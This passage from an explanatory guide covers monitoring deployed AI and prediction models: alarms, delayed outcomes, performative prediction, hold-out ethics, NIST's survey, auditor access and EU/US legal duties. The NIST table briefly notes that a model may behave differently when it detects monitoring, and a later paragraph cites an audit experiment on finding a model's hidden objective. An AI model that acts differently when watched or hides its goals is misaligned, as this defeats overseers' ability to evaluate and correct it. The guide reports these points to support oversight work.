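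### Responding to an alarm

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Investigate | After every alarm, starting with the data feed, the software version and the reviewers' marking |
| Recalibrate | The system still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low |
| Restrict | The failures are concentrated in one group, task or site |
| Roll back | A new version caused the problem, and the old snapshot is still available |

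*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a shutdown. The insurer might investigate at 9.6% and switch the assistant off at 15%. The paper also advises against retraining until staff have found the cause. If the data feed is mixing up two fields, for example, retraining would adapt the model to the mistake, and the model would then fail when somebody fixed the feed.

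Switching a system off also creates extra work. When one of Mayo Clinic's programs failed to outline the arteries of the head and neck, specialists had to do it from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. A plan that includes a stop threshold should therefore specify who will do this work and who has the authority to switch the system off at weekends.

### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

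Evaluators can monitor an assistant by checking its replies, but they can't check a prediction until the outcome is known. If a score predicts hospital admission within 90 days, a fault that begins in January may not show up until April. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes control charts as unsuitable for its purpose because the true answer isn't available soon after the prediction. Evaluators should leave out cases whose 90 days have not passed. Otherwise recent patients will seem healthier than earlier ones because they have had less time to be admitted.

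In other cases the outcome never becomes known. A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-standing version of this problem in medicine, called verification bias, in which a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination, such as a biopsy.

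Suppose the insurer also uses a tool to find fraudulent claims. The tool flags 150 of 1,000 claims, including 80 of the 100 that are fraudulent. If staff investigate only flagged claims, they will never learn about the other 20, and the tool will seem to catch all fraud.

A random audit can correct this. If staff also investigate a random tenth of the 850 unflagged claims, they should find about two frauds. Each represents ten, so staff would estimate that the tool missed 20 frauds and caught 80%. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 53% to 94%, and the insurer would have to combine several months of audits to get a more precise estimate.

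### Predictions that change what they predict

Some outcomes are misleading because the system has altered them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a traffic forecast can change which road drivers take. They define a model's performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

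Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a case together with its outcome, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about that case. E is the average, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on this model's predictions. Unlike in an ordinary evaluation, this distribution can change with the model, so data collected under the old model may not show how well a new one would do.

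A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it more likely to come true. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. As an invented illustration, suppose that 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the true risk. The bank predicts 8%, and 9.6% default. It retrains the model, which now predicts 9.6%, and 9.9% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 10%.

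Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict it. The bank's monitoring would show perfect calibration, even though a quarter more borrowers default than would have at the normal interest rate.

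A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes it less likely to come true. This is usually the aim in medicine. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A tool flags 150 patients, including 80 of these 100, and the extra treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
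|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 = 80% | 40 of 60 = 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 150 = 53% | 40 of 150 = 27% |

The tool looks worse on both measures because it helped 40 people. A control chart for either measure could raise an alarm, and if nurses began to ignore the alerts, both measures would return to their original levels. Retraining on these records could do harm, because the new model would learn that patients like those flagged have a 27% risk instead of 53%, and it might stop flagging some of them.

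### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can also look better because it is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating the patients with the worst predicted survival. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy.

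Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive if treated and 20 if not. If the hospital follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

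Evaluators can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing how people use the prediction. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, if a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a fall in AUC means the model helped and a rise means it did harm. If the hospital used to treat everybody, the reverse is true. They prove this only for a simple case with one treatment and one yes-or-no characteristic, and few hospitals treated everybody or nobody before they had a model. But the simple case shows that an AUC that doesn't fall after release is not evidence of benefit.

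In the same simple case, they show that a model well calibrated both before and after release is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed anybody's outcome. This is a problem for monitoring plans that treat stable calibration as a sign of success.

### Finding out what would have happened

To judge a tool that changes outcomes, evaluators need to know what would have happened without it. A hospital can estimate this by withholding the tool's alerts for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set, while still recording their scores. It can then measure the tool's accuracy in patients whose care the tool did not affect, and can retrain the model on their data. Comparing outcomes in the hold-out set with those in other patients also shows whether the tool improves patients' health.

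Withholding alerts to measure sensitivity can harm many patients. If the invented hospital withheld alerts for a random 1,000 of its next 10,000 patients, it could expect to measure a sensitivity of about 80%, with an interval from 71% to 87%. About 40 of those 1,000 patients would deteriorate because their alerts were withheld.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses when it is acceptable to have a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the risk score. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by saying that nobody knows which treatment is better, but they can't say that about a score already known to help. The argument for a hold-out set is instead that the score will become less accurate for everyone if the hospital can't retrain it safely, so a few patients go without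 it for the benefit of the rest.

Asking for consent makes this fairer to those patients. But volunteers may differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but care then differs between places.

Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors weigh the score alongside much other information, and a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They call a hold-out set for the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics, since sepsis can kill quickly and the patients are often too ill to consent. That judgement depends on the alerts being helpful. The original version did poorly in some outside tests,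 and a hospital that doubts the alerts help would have a good case for an ordinary randomised trial with ethical review.

Staged release is easier to defend, because few organisations can introduce a system everywhere at once. Mayo Clinic starts with a limited release and a study with volunteer radiologists, then usually makes a program available at one site before the others. If the order of sites is random, the later ones form a fair comparison group. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that introduced a score for emergency admissions in this way. The comparison ends when the last site gets the system, so it can't detect a problem that begins two years later.

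Statistical adjustment doesn't require withholding anything. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high-risk prediction by arranging a follow-up appointment. If only one in five high-risk patients goes without an appointment, evaluators can count each patient without one five times to estimate what would happen with no follow-up. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's health. It also gets harder as doctors trust the model more, because eventually almost no high-risk patients go without an appointment.

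In one simulation study, a monitoring chart that did not account for the effects of treatment was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments sped up detection in only some scenarios. The most sensitive method checked whether predictions were overconfident in any group of patients, but its results are harder to interpret than a change in positive predictive value.

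Organisations that don't know whether their predictions affect outcomes can test this. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervening in a limited number of cases, and repeating the test because the answer may change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes CheckerBoard, a method that aims to distinguish drift caused by a model from drift with outside causes.

Many uses of AI raise no serious ethical problem here. A shop can withhold its product recommendations from 5% of customers without harming anyone.

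### NIST's survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, surveys what makes monitoring difficult. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

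| Category | What it measures | A difficulty people raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Too little research on feedback between them |
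| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Other problems affected every category. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring methods and that companies had little incentive to report incidents. Some did not know where to report a fault in a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also disagreed about basic matters such as how often to monitor and who should do it.

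Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. This suggests that researchers have neglected human factors, which practitioners worry about. But the workshops were by invitation or for consortium members, and the quotations come from notes, so the survey is better evidence of what concerns people in the field than of how common each problem is. It does not test any monitoring method. *New Report*, NIST's accompanying announcement, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space".

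### Privacy and access for outsiders

To review a random sample, somebody has to read real conversations, which can include medical, financial or legal secrets. One workshop participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs while protecting privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an AI agent's actions can identify the person it was working for.

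One compromise is to report only patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic's Clio tool does. This protects privacy but loses detail, and Clio can't determine for certain what a user intended. A summary might show that thousands of people asked about medicines, but not whether the answers were right. To check the answers, an organisation could have a few trained reviewers read a small sample with identifying details removed, and delete the sample after a fixed period. Strict limits on access can slow down an investigation, as they did in 2025 when Anthropic investigated faults in how it served its models.

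Outside auditors usually have even less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes three levels of access. Most academics, journalists and users have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and observe outputs. Trusted third parties may get grey-box access, which includes some documents and controlled tests. A company's own teams have white-box access to the model and its training data, and regulators have access somewhere between grey-box and white-box.

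The level of access can decide whether an audit succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Workshop participants also said that outside evaluations are often done only once, so they may miss later changes.

Access does not settle every dispute, because measures of fairness can conflict. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica and the tool's developer applied different measures to the same data and disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. The monitoring plan is a good place to specify the measure in advance.

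If the law or a contract prevents a company from sharing its logs, the company could run an auditor's tests itself, as the city of Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The auditor could ask to include some cases with known results, to check that the company ran the tests properly.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must monitor them and retain any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

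The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

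The United States has no general law of this kind, and NIST's survey creates no obligations. However, federal agencies must continuously monitor "high-impact" AI under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (M-25-21), which Rao and colleagues cite. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

Makers of medical devices, including AI devices, must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Updating such a device can require the regulator's approval. In 2022 Feng, Phillips and colleagues wrote that the FDA did not allow changes to an algorithm after approval. The agency can now approve a plan for specified updates in advance, so a maker that expects to recalibrate its model can include the recalibration in its application.
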